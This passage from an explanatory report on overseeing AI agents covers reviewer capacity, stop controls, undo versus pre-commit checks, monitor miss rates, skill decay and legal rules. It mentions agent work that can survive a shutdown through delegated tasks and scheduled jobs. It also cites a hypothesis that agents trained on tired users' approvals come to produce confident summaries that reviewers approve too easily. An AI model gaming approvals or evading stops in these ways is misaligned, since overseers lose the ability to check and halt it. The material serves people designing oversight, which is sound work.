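The timing fits the regulators' view that the pause helped, but a single event can't prove it. A halt triggered at a price extreme will often come just before a recovery, even if it has no effect. The halt also covered only one market. The selling program kept running until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, and at about 2:45 a second shortage of buyers began, this time in individual shares. A company that pauses one agent likewise has to consider what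 the others will do during the pause.

### Slowing every competitor at once

The exchange could pause everyone, but a single trader who waited five seconds before each trade would lose business to the others. Oktenli similarly rejects slowing military autonomous systems to human speed in general, because an enemy who didn't slow down would gain the advantage. He would hold only the actions with serious consequences and let the system collect information or move freely, which reduces the disadvantage but doesn't remove it.

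Budish, Cramton and Shim's *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) proposed a way to remove the advantage of being slightly faster. On most exchanges, computers process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose the E-Mini rises in Chicago. Shares in a New York fund that tracks the same index are then briefly too cheap. The dealer who offered them at the old price rushes to withdraw the offer, while other traders rush to accept it. Whoever is fastest wins, even by a tiny fraction of a second, so they all have a reason to keep paying for faster connections. These opportunities lasted a median of 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011.

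In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as 100 milliseconds, and then processes them together at one price that balances supply and demand. The dealer usually has time to withdraw the old offer. If several traders still want to buy, they compete by offering a better price. Being 0.1 milliseconds faster matters only when news arrives in the last 0.1 milliseconds of the interval, which happens one time in a thousand if the interval is 100 milliseconds.

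Batch auctions held every tenth of a second are too fast for human review, but they show how a shared rule can remove the reward for being slightly faster. An online marketplace could let every seller's pricing agent change prices only once an hour, which would give each seller time to check a change without falling behind. But such a rule needs an operator who can enforce it, and two armies, or companies that compete in separate markets, don't have one.

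### Limiting what reaches the reviewers

A company can also slow its agents by limiting how much work they send to people. In an August 2026 proposal, Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the condition as

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of items submitted for review, L is the reviewing time each one needs (not the loss, as above) and C is the reviewing time available. Naito is concerned with patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can use AI to submit more. Once submissions exceed the limit, reviewers either skip some or read all of them less carefully.

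If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3). Halving the growth rate to 15% nearly doubles the time left before overload, assuming that capacity stays the same.

Naito proposes that an institution cap the total work it admits. It would estimate the work in each submission from things a computer can count, such as the pages and claims in a patent application, because judging the content would take up the time the cap is meant to protect. People who wanted to submit more would have to wait, with the waiting time tied to their identity. In a simulation with assumed growth rates, this postponed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. Most of the simulated cases lost that advantage if the effect faded within about six years. Naito presents the idea as a way to gain time and has not tried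 it in a real institution.

A company can enforce the cap more easily on its own agents, but the cap has to be lower than Naito's condition suggests. The earlier team of four had 240 minutes of reviewing time an hour and needed two minutes per request, so by that condition it could accept 120 requests an hour. Yet at 118, the average wait was already 29 minutes, because requests arrive unevenly. A cap of 100 would keep the average wait near two minutes, but the 59 agents that produced the 118 requests would have to work about 15% more slowly, or nine of them would have to stop.

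One simple method is to limit each agent to one open request. An agent waiting for an answer can't add to the queue, so agents slow down automatically when reviewers fall behind. But counting requests or pages measures only the reviewers' workload, not the damage an action could do, since a request to delete a database can be one line long.

### Stopping an agent in time

A stop during execution has to satisfy a condition similar to the one for review:

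detection time + decision time + shutdown time < time until the harm.

Suppose the shop's agent wrongly starts to delete all 12,000 customer records at 50 a second, which would take 240 seconds. A monitor raises the alarm after 1,500 deletions, 30 seconds in. The duty manager needs 90 seconds to open the alert, understand it and press stop, and the software needs another 20 seconds to shut the agent down. Deletions continue until then, so although the agent stops after 140 seconds, well before it would have finished, it has already deleted 7,000 records.

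| Arrangement | Detection | Decision | Shutdown | Total | Records deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager decides | 30 s | 90 s | 20 s | 140 s | 7,000 |
| The monitor stops the agent alone | 30 s | 0 s | 20 s | 50 s | 2,500 |
| The manager decides, with a limit of 5 deletions a second | 300 s | 90 s | 20 s | 410 s | 2,050 |
| Automatic stop and speed limit | 300 s | 0 s | 20 s | 320 s | 1,600 |

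The speed limit makes the stop take almost three times as long but saves nearly 5,000 records. Most of the remaining loss happens before detection, because the monitor still doesn't raise an alarm until 1,500 records have been deleted. With the speed limit and an alarm at 100 deletions, the manager could stop the agent after 130 seconds and 650 deletions. But the lower threshold would also cause more false alarms.

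A stop control helps only once someone detects the problem. According to Perez, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stopped an attack on its systems in July 2026 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later. Automatic monitors also miss many problems. The monitor tested in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* missed 38.7% of all violations and detected only 24.8% of those in which a robot came too close to a person.

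Stopping one program may also leave the work running elsewhere. The agent may have handed part of its task to other agents, scheduled a job for midnight or placed 500 emails in a queue. The shutdown has to stop all of these and cancel the agent's credentials. Trying to stop a fault can also make it worse, as when Knight Capital's staff removed the new code from seven working servers and spread the fault to them.

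Perez studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two language models classified about 1,400 reported incidents, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that Perez kept, nobody had stopped the system. People mostly lacked a technical means of stopping the system in incidents with agents, and the legal or institutional power to do so in harms such as false information. Stops are probably more common than these figures suggest, since people seldom report an incident that somebody prevented early.

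An organisation also has to name the person who must stop an agent, and have that person practise, because a working stop button can go unused. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that people passed the man for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, although the button was marked and anyone could have pressed it.

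### Users who approve less and interrupt more

Many programmers already rely on stopping an agent more than on approving its steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code before auto mode existed. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

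Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users replace step-by-step approval with active monitoring. It also lists other possible reasons: experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction, and the default settings at the time steered beginners towards approving each action. Software is also easier to test before release than work in many other fields.

The reasons for interrupting suggest that few of these stops were about safety. In 32% of cases, people supplied missing information or corrected the agent, and some of these interruptions may have prevented harm. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. These percentages are approximate because an AI model sorted the reasons.

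Timing limits what an interruption can achieve. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and a single destructive command can finish in much less than a second. A user who watches closely can stop an agent that is slowly going wrong, but can't stop that command in time. At their peak, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen attentively for that long.

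Anthropic's agent also stopped by itself to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. These questions help when an agent detects its own uncertainty, but an agent that misinterprets its task without detecting any won't ask.

### Judging effects first or undoing them later

If a stop comes too late, people can only try to undo the action. In October 2026 Wu and colleagues compared undoing actions with checking them just before their effects become final. Their own system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the project. A separate AI model reads a report of what changed, and the software then keeps the result or restores the earlier state. They compared Caper with YoloFS, the file system described earlier, which shows the agent itself a list of changes after each command and lets it reverse them.

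| Result | No check | Agent can undo (YoloFS) | Effects judged first (Caper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-damage tasks that ended in harm | 71.6% | 35.3% | 7.8% |
| Hidden-damage tasks completed safely | 17.6% | 22.5% | 60.8% |
| Broader set of tasks that ended in harm | 19.7% | 21.2% | 6.7% |

Harm occurred in 36 of the 102 hidden-damage tasks with YoloFS and in 8 with Caper. With YoloFS, undoing worked well when the agent tried it. The agent reversed something in 66 runs, and only three of those ended in harm. It reversed nothing in the other 36 runs, and 33 of those ended in harm, usually because the agent didn't recognise the damage or didn't act on it.

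Wu and colleagues conclude that something outside the agent should judge its actions before their effects are final. Their experiment changed both the timing and the source of the judgment, so it can't show how much each contributed. For files, a separate model that could order changes undone afterwards might have done nearly as well. The test also left out the human review of all changes that YoloFS normally allows at the end. A reviewer might have rejected some of the 36 harmful results.

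On the broader tasks, Wu and colleagues report that YoloFS left slightly more harm than no check. The difference may well be chance, because the 95% intervals overlap widely (18.1–24.7% with YoloFS and 16.6–23.1% with no check). The two also ran in different agent software. Wu and colleagues explain the result by saying that nobody can take back a credential, such as a password or access key, once a program has sent it. Their breakdown of the harm supports this only in part. Harm from outbound network traffic was more common with YoloFS (19.2% compared with 9.6%), but so were destroyed files, which an agent can often restore, and information leaks were slightly less common.

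Restoring a project returns the files on the company's computer to their earlier state, but it doesn't affect a copy of a password on a stranger's computer. The company can make that copy useless by cancelling the password and issuing a new one, but it can't undo what the stranger has already done, such as downloading the customer list. Caper deals with this by cutting off the network while a command runs and alerting the model to any attempt to connect before any data leaves.

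The check adds little delay for an agent that works for several minutes, but it would be too slow for a trading program. The separate model took a median of 3.2 seconds per command, and the sealed copy added about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one.

Actions taken outside a sealed copy can seldom be undone completely. If the shop's agent deletes 412 customer records at 10 a.m. and someone notices at 3 p.m., restoring the whole database would also erase five hours of new orders. The shop needs a way to restore only the deleted records, and it has to find the mistake before the next backup replaces the old one.

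### Lost speed and false halts

Holds take less of reviewers' time if a company uses them only for actions that nobody could undo. In a sample of nearly a million tool uses by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, a system that takes 1,000 actions an hour would need eight holds, or about 16 minutes of reviewing at two minutes each. The share could be much higher for some companies, because almost half of the sample was software work, and an agent that answers customers, for example, sends irreversible messages all day. An AI model also judged each action separately, so the estimate would miss cases where several reversible steps added up to something permanent.

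Removing approvals seems to increase output. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of proposed code changes). But Anthropic sells the product, and teams that adopted auto mode may already have been more productive. The figure also doesn't measure how many of the changes were useful. Still, it suggests why a team will resist a hold on every command.

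False halts take up a larger share of people's time than of the agents'. Suppose a monitor wrongly stops each of 50 agents once per 100 hours of work, and each stop takes 15 minutes to resolve. The agents lose only 0.25% of their working time, but someone has to investigate a stop every two hours, day and night, or about 360 times a month. If only one real fault occurs that month, the person on duty may well be so used to false alarms that they restart the agent without looking.

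A company that can suspend a single tool or type of action can stop an agent that is behaving suspiciously early, because it loses little if the suspicion is wrong. Anthropic made a much broader stop in June 2026, when the American government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. It could not sort its users by nationality, so, as Perez recounts, it withdrew both models from everyone. One of them, Fable 5, became available worldwide again only on 1 July. Someone also has to decide beforehand what evidence is needed before a stopped agent can restart. Perez examined forty laws and other governance instruments on AI and found binding duties to stop a system in only seven, none of which fully explained when the system could resume.

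## Skill, staffing and responsibility

After a redesign, people set the limits, judge the few actions that exceed them, watch the agents as a group and answer for the results, instead of clicking through every request.

### Operators, supervisors and owners

Ghanem treats these as three separate jobs because each needs different skills and works on a different timescale. In a company like the shop, the jobs might look like this.

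| | Operator | Supervisor | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Approves or performs single actions | Watches all the agents, adjusts limits within policy and audits samples | Decides what the agents are for, sets policy, accepts the remaining risk and answers for results |
| Knowledge | How to do the task without the AI | How the agents, tools and queues affect one another | What the business needs and the worst case that each limit allows |
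| Time | More than one review takes, for every request | Uninterrupted periods on watch, and separate time for audits | Days to draft an envelope, and time for each renewal |
| Power | To refuse any request without penalty | To stop any agent at once | To change or withdraw any limit |

Ghanem says that an operator without the necessary competence, information and time does not provide oversight, and that a company should not count them as if they did. He suggests comparing how often operators refuse requests with how often the system is known to be wrong. If 2% of requests are wrong and an operator catches half of those, they should refuse about five requests in 500. The chance that such an operator would refuse none of the 500 is less than 1%, so having no refusals is a strong sign of rubber-stamping.

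Staff may have the authority to refuse an order but little incentive to use it. Suppose a clerk thinks an order has a 5% chance of being wrong. A wrong order would cost the shop €5,000 and a delay would cost €20, so the shop would gain from a closer look. But if the clerk's manager counts how many orders she clears and complains about delays, every closer look counts against her, while approving the order gets her into trouble at most one time in twenty. The shop should leave delayed and refused orders out of her targets and accept some mistaken refusals as a normal part of review.

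A supervisor needs information from outside the agents' own records. In *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues show that if two situations produce the same record, no monitor that reads only the record can tell them apart. When the shop's stock system wrongly reported an empty warehouse, the agent's log looked just as it would have if the boxes had run out, so someone had to go and check the warehouse.

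Li and colleagues also give a rule for how far apart checks can be. If each step is correct with a probability of at least p, given that the earlier steps were correct, then L steps in a row are all correct with a probability of at least pᴸ. To keep that probability at or above a target τ (tau), the longest stretch between checks is

L = ln τ ÷ ln p, rounded down.

If each step is 95% reliable and the target is a 50% chance that every step is correct, a supervisor can leave 13 steps between checks. A 90% target would allow only two steps, or 105 if each step were 99.9% reliable. The rule is cautious because it counts an error as a failure even if the agent repairs it in a later step.

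Ghanem says the owner should be independent of the team that builds or runs the agents. Ana Ruiz does not quite meet this condition, because she heads the purchasing department, which benefits when orders go through quickly. She is also an operator, because she approves the orders that exceed her own limit. A small shop may have no one else, but it can at least have the accountant agree to any wider limit.

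### How automation wears away skill

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), explains why it is hard to supervise a machine that usually works, drawing mainly on industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts that the designers could not work out how to automate. These usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

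Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to its target level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge points out that an expert who has only been monitoring may have become a beginner again. Operators also usually take over when something has gone wrong, so the work is harder than normal.

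Operators also need up-to-date knowledge of the plant. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act quickly after an alarm can't do that and has to decide with very little information.

Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People also can't check in real time that a faster computer is following its rules, so they can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable.

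An employee who reviews agents' requests all day gets plenty of practice, as Bainbridge noted of operators who deal with frequent alarms. Her argument that skills fade without practice applies better to a company whose redesign has succeeded, because people make fewer real decisions as limits and automated checks improve. If the agents need an emergency stop once every two months and six duty managers share the work, each manager will stop an agent about once a year.

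She also worried that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* raises the same concern about a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing any.

Bainbridge recommended that operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training should teach general strategies. She did not expect practice to help with failures that develop within seconds, which need a reliable automatic response. She thought engineers should not build the plant if they can't provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most training.

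The shop could have its staff do the purchasing by hand one morning a month, so that they are able to take over when a price rise suspends the agent.

Practice and rest take reviewers away from the queue, so the company needs enough staff to cover that time. Suppose each of the four reviewers in the first example spends a tenth of the day working without AI and another tenth on breaks. On average, 3.2 of them are then available, and they can review 96 requests an hour. Because 100 arrive each hour, the queue keeps growing. The company needs five reviewers to keep an average of four on the queue.

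### The claim that agents make their overseers worse

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that current ways of building and deploying agents harm people's ability to oversee them, or, in their phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper reviews other people's research and reports no new experiment.

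In one cited study of AI agents, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other studies found that people took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. These findings show that people often check AI poorly, but they don't show that people's checking has become worse.

The evidence that skills decline is less direct. It includes research on other uses of AI and automation, developers' accounts of their own work, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues call the brain study initial evidence. Writing an essay is a different task from approving an agent's actions, and people whose brains work less hard when they have help have not necessarily lost an ability. A better test would follow the same reviewers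 for a year and measure how many errors they catch without AI at the start and at the end.

Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility that poor oversight could make the agents worse. Developers may train agents on users' approvals. A tired user approves confident summaries and simple plans more readily, so training could favour agents that produce them, even if no developer intended this. The next user would then have even less reason to look closely.

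Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise and follow over many steps. That explains why adapting is harder, but it doesn't show that people won't manage it. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with a second objection, that better displays and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that no display can cure fatigue after hours of approvals or give reviewers expertise they lack.

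Their remedies for developers include several described earlier, such as having people judge a request before they see the agent's recommendation. They also suggest asking short questions at serious moments, such as "What evidence would change your mind?"

For employers, they recommend:

- enforced breaks, and shifts that divide long or serious tasks among several people;
- rotation between work with AI and the same work without it;
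- training in how AI output goes wrong and in how to notice one's own fatigue;
- reviewers who know the work and don't benefit from approving it;
- rewards for careful review in place of targets for output.

They would also monitor the reviewers. Reviewers may have stopped checking if their reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or if they stop asking for evidence when the stakes rise. A reviewer who misses a planted error could get a break or more training. Bainbridge warned that operators lose trust in a computer that is made to fail more often to keep them alert, so staff should know that some errors are planted.

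Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. People also change their behaviour to suit a measure. If managers reward longer reviews, reviewers can leave the window open. Breaks, rotation and independent reviewers avoid this problem, and help even when a reviewer is too tired to notice that their judgment has slipped. The paper does not test whether the remedies work, together or separately.

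### What developers say about their own approvals

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. (They are a different group from the Wu and colleagues who built Caper.) Over five weeks in August and September 2026, they recruited 124 respondents through social media and referrals and 79 through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Half the respondents used agents every day, and nearly two-thirds lived in the United States.

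The sample does not represent developers in general. The researchers removed 251 of the 583 submissions because people had finished suspiciously fast, and removed others that were incomplete, duplicated or apparently written by AI. They may have discarded some honest answers. The main results pointed in the same direction in both recruitment groups.

Only 41 of the 203 developers (20%) said they logged or audited their agents' actions, while 63% said they required approval or a warning before risky actions. But 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secrets, without looking closely.

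Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not reliably as careful about its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Among people who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. This difference remained when the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

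Approving an action without close review is sometimes reasonable, since many actions are harmless and familiar. The survey also relied on people's descriptions of their own behaviour, and it can't show how many of those approvals were mistakes.

Most developers (83%) said that agents reduced their workload. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents reported both. Developers most often gave that rating to understanding code they had not written, tracking changes across files and sessions, and dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct. An employer that counts only the time saved on writing code will underestimate the work that remains. Wu and colleagues recommend that managers count supervision as work and allow time for it.

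The survey results are also a reason not to let individual employees set permissions. Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in eleven activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation, and differences between activities only 2%. In a company where employees choose their own settings, an action's tier may depend more on who is using the agent than on how risky the action is.

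Half of the developers said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 46% worried that others would hold them responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who had limited control over an automated system but takes most of the blame when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest operator similarly protects the reputation of the system and those behind it.

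One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps.

Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she points to other people who influenced it. Designers had left the water level off the display. Managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe but kept the reactor running. Workers had instructions to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

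A reviewer at an approval point may have ten seconds to approve a command. If the command destroys a database, the log will contain the reviewer's name, but it may not show that 40 other requests were waiting or that the screen left out which database the command would affect. A fair record would include what the reviewer saw, how long they had and how many requests were waiting. Investigators could then ask who set the staffing level and who designed the screen.

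### Control that responds to human reasons

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask what kind of control people must have to be fairly held responsible for what a machine does. They argue that a person's presence is not enough, since someone who pushes a button by reflex when a light comes on controls very little. They propose two necessary conditions for control, tracking and tracing.

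*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons for acting and to the facts that bear on them, so it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. Software that learned to tell wolves from huskies failed this condition. It gave the right answers, but it did so by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

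The shop's purchasing agent had the same defect when the stock system failed. Ruiz bought boxes because the shop needed them, while the agent was responding to a number on a screen, and nobody could see the difference as long as the number was right.

The reasons a system tracks can be those of a designer, a manager or a legislator rather than the person at the controls, and people may disagree about whose reasons should count. Tracking also doesn't guarantee good results, since a system can track bad reasons.

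*Tracing* means that people can follow an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understood the system or should have. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash but is responsible for choosing to drink. Similarly, a pilot who can't override a collision-avoidance system in time may be responsible for failing to check beforehand how it worked. If the pilot made every reasonable check, the designers or mechanics may be responsible instead.

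### Whether advance approval counts as control

The agent orders €1,900 worth of boxes at three in the morning on the twentieth day of Ruiz's envelope. Ruiz is asleep and has never seen the order, so it is not obvious whether she controlled it.

There is a good case that Ruiz controlled the purchase. She chose the supplier, the product and the maximum price, and if she had chosen differently the software would have refused the order. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* describes meaningful human control as something people can have over a system without operating it. Li and colleagues likewise hold that people must authorise and revise the standards, while machines can carry out routine checks. Ruiz spent a week on those standards. A clerk who approved the order in ten seconds would have been closer to the decision but given it much less thought.

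The objection is that Ruiz approved a kind of order without knowing the facts about this one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite some writers on autonomous weapons who argue that a person must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. A commander who authorises attacks on a type of vehicle on Monday can't know whether one of those vehicles will be carrying children on Tuesday. Answering for a result is also different from controlling it, since a parliament may answer for a speed limit without controlling how each person drives.

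*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that a person's involvement does not guarantee that they are effective when a system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. This is a reason not to call Ruiz's signature control if she could not foresee what the agent would do, and equally not to call a near-time decision control if it leaves the person no time to think.

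It is reasonable to say that Ruiz controlled the order without seeing it if four conditions were met. She must have understood the agent well enough to expect orders like this one, and she must have been free to set stricter limits. The agent must have been able to detect the things that would have changed her mind, such as a full warehouse. And someone must have been able to stop or reverse the order in time, unless she had knowingly accepted the possible loss.

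With the faulty stock system, she could limit the shop's loss to €10,000 before someone read the log, but she didn't control whether the orders made sense. Such partial control may be enough for ordering cardboard boxes, but it isn't enough for an attack that could kill the wrong people, because nobody can reverse a death. Approving such an attack in advance is defensible only if the system can reliably recognise the facts that would have made the commander hold fire.

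### What the law requires

The legal rules are less strict than the call for a near-time decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the American military's Directive 3000.09 do not require a person to approve every action, although the two European rules require human involvement in certain decisions.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It would not normally cover an agent that orders boxes. Providers must enable the people overseeing a high-risk system to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and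 support.

A company could meet these requirements with a supervisor who monitors and intervenes. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

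These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It would cover an agent that refuses a customer's loan, but not one that chooses a box supplier. Fully automated decisions are still allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention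 and contest the result.

Where none of these exceptions applies, a person has to take part in every such decision. The World Economic Forum article explains that regulators do not accept a token review. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the machine and enough knowledge to weigh all the relevant data. A lender that gives its staff ten seconds per refusal would have trouble showing that they weigh all the data.

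The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, reissued on 25 January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They need not approve each target, because the directive covers weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use.

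The directive also requires something close to an envelope. A weapon must complete its attack within a time, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing.

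## A worked redesign and how to test it

The company with 1,000 agent actions an hour still has four reviewers. At first it sent them one action in ten and allowed two minutes to review each action, which came to 200 minutes of work an hour. The redesign below allocates the same 200 minutes differently. All the numbers are assumptions, and a real company would have to replace them with its own measurements.

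| Actions per hour | Rule | Work for people | Minutes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 that someone can undo | Run inside an envelope | Audit 18 afterwards, 2 minutes each | 36 |
| 80 that share a purpose and a tool with others | Wait for a grouped review | Review 8 groups of ten, 8 minutes each | 64 |
| 20 that nobody can undo | Hold for up to 30 minutes, then refuse | Review each one alone, 5 minutes each | 100 |
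| 1,000 in total | | | 200 |

Reviewers now spend five minutes instead of two on each of the 20 most serious actions, and 48 seconds on each of the 80 in groups. Suppose each of these 100 actions has a 1% chance of being wrong, and that a mistake costs $50,000 among the 20 and $2,000 among the 80. The expected loss before review is then $10,000 an hour from the 20 and $1,600 from the 80. If reviewers used to catch half the errors in both sets, the redesign prevents more loss than the old process did if they now catch more than 58% of the errors in the 20, even if they catch none in the 80. The company has to test whether three extra minutes per action are enough to pass that threshold.

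The reviewers are still busy 83% of the time, but each piece of work now takes longer, so the earlier queueing formula gives an average wait of about four minutes, up from two. If reviewers always take held actions first, those actions wait only a little over a minute, and the groups and audits wait longer. The hold lasts 30 minutes because some reviews take much longer than average. If review times vary as widely as the formula assumes, one review in twenty takes more than 15 minutes, so a 15-minute hold would run out on about one request every hour.

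### Where the design breaks

Suppose 1% of the 900 actions are in the wrong tier. Perhaps the managers rated a change to a customer's address as reversible, without realising that the software also sends the new address to a marketing partner. Nine irreversible actions an hour then run before anyone has seen them. Auditors check a random 2% of the 900, so they see one of these actions about every five and a half hours, after about 50 have run. If they recognise the mistake only half the time, they take about 11 hours to catch it, and about 100 actions run by then.

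The company has to correct the tier list. Adding reviewers would not help, because these actions never reach them. The company can find the mistake sooner by sampling each kind of action separately. If the 900 fall into 36 kinds and auditors check one action from each of 18 kinds every hour, they can cover all 36 every two hours. They have to check whether someone could actually undo the action, as well as whether it was right.

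Moving the nine actions to the held tier adds 45 minutes of review work per hour, which brings the total to 245 minutes. Four reviewers have only 240. The team seemed large enough only because the list was wrong, so the company needs a fifth reviewer, or fewer agents, on the day it corrects the list.

If the number of held actions doubles to 40 an hour, the review work rises to 300 minutes an hour. Reviewing held actions first protects them for a while, but it leaves 60 minutes of grouped reviews and audits undone every hour. A fifth reviewer would bring capacity to exactly 300 minutes, which still isn't enough because requests arrive unevenly. The company needs six reviewers, or it has to slow its agents by a third.

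*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, recommends setting a maximum load that a reviewer can sustain for each risk tier and period of time. If the load exceeds that maximum, the system must slow down, pause agents with less important work, or add reviewers. Reading faster, which overloaded teams tend to do, is not among these options. If the four reviewers cut each held action to two and a half minutes, the total would return to 200 minutes and the queue would look normal, but the most serious actions would lose half their review time.

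In the example, the maximum could be 50 minutes of review an hour for each person on duty. Hiring and training a reviewer takes weeks, while software can pause an agent at once, so the software should pause agents automatically and a manager can decide later whether to hire.

When one reviewer is absent, the other three have 180 minutes for 200 minutes of work. The limit on the agents therefore has to change with the number of reviewers on duty, including during lunch. Four reviewers can handle 1,000 actions an hour, so the company can allow 250 for each reviewer present and slow the agents to 750 when one is ill. Postponing the audits would also bring the work below 180 minutes, but this is safe only while the unaudited actions can still be undone.

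Finally, suppose one of the held actions has a one-minute decision window. On the same assumption about review times, only about 18% of reviews that average five minutes would finish in time, even if someone could start immediately. Extra staff can't fix that, so the company has to lengthen the window or change the action.

The company can delay a message to customers, for example. For an urgent step such as disconnecting a server, it can make the step easier to undo and move it into an envelope, or replace it with a smaller step that the agent may take alone. If neither is possible, the company has to accept the damage that waiting may cause.

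### The remedies side by side

The redesign combines several remedies because they fail in different ways. The times for envelopes, groups and holds come from the example.

| Remedy | Reviewer time | Delay to the action | Error it tends to miss | Who in effect decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers | None per action, but people must rate each kind and revise the ratings | None in the low tiers | A whole kind of action with too low a rating | Whoever rates the actions |
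| Envelopes | 36 minutes an hour for audits, plus time to write and renew the limits | None inside the limits | Permitted steps that do harm together, and conditions nobody foresaw | The owner, in advance |
| Grouped review | 48 seconds per action | A few minutes for the group to fill, then the wait and the review | One bad request among nine good ones | The reviewer, within groups that software has formed |
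| Support tools | Less per review, minus the time spent checking the tool | Shorter, because reviews are quicker | Anything the screen leaves out | The reviewer, using facts that the tool's designer chose |
| Automated approvers | Little, apart from exceptions and sampling | Usually seconds | Harm that the command doesn't show, and mistakes the approver shares with the agent | The approver, under rules from its supplier and the owner |
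| Holds | 5 minutes per action | Up to 30 minutes | Harm caused by waiting, and bad requests that look right | The reviewer, or whoever chose the default if nobody answers |

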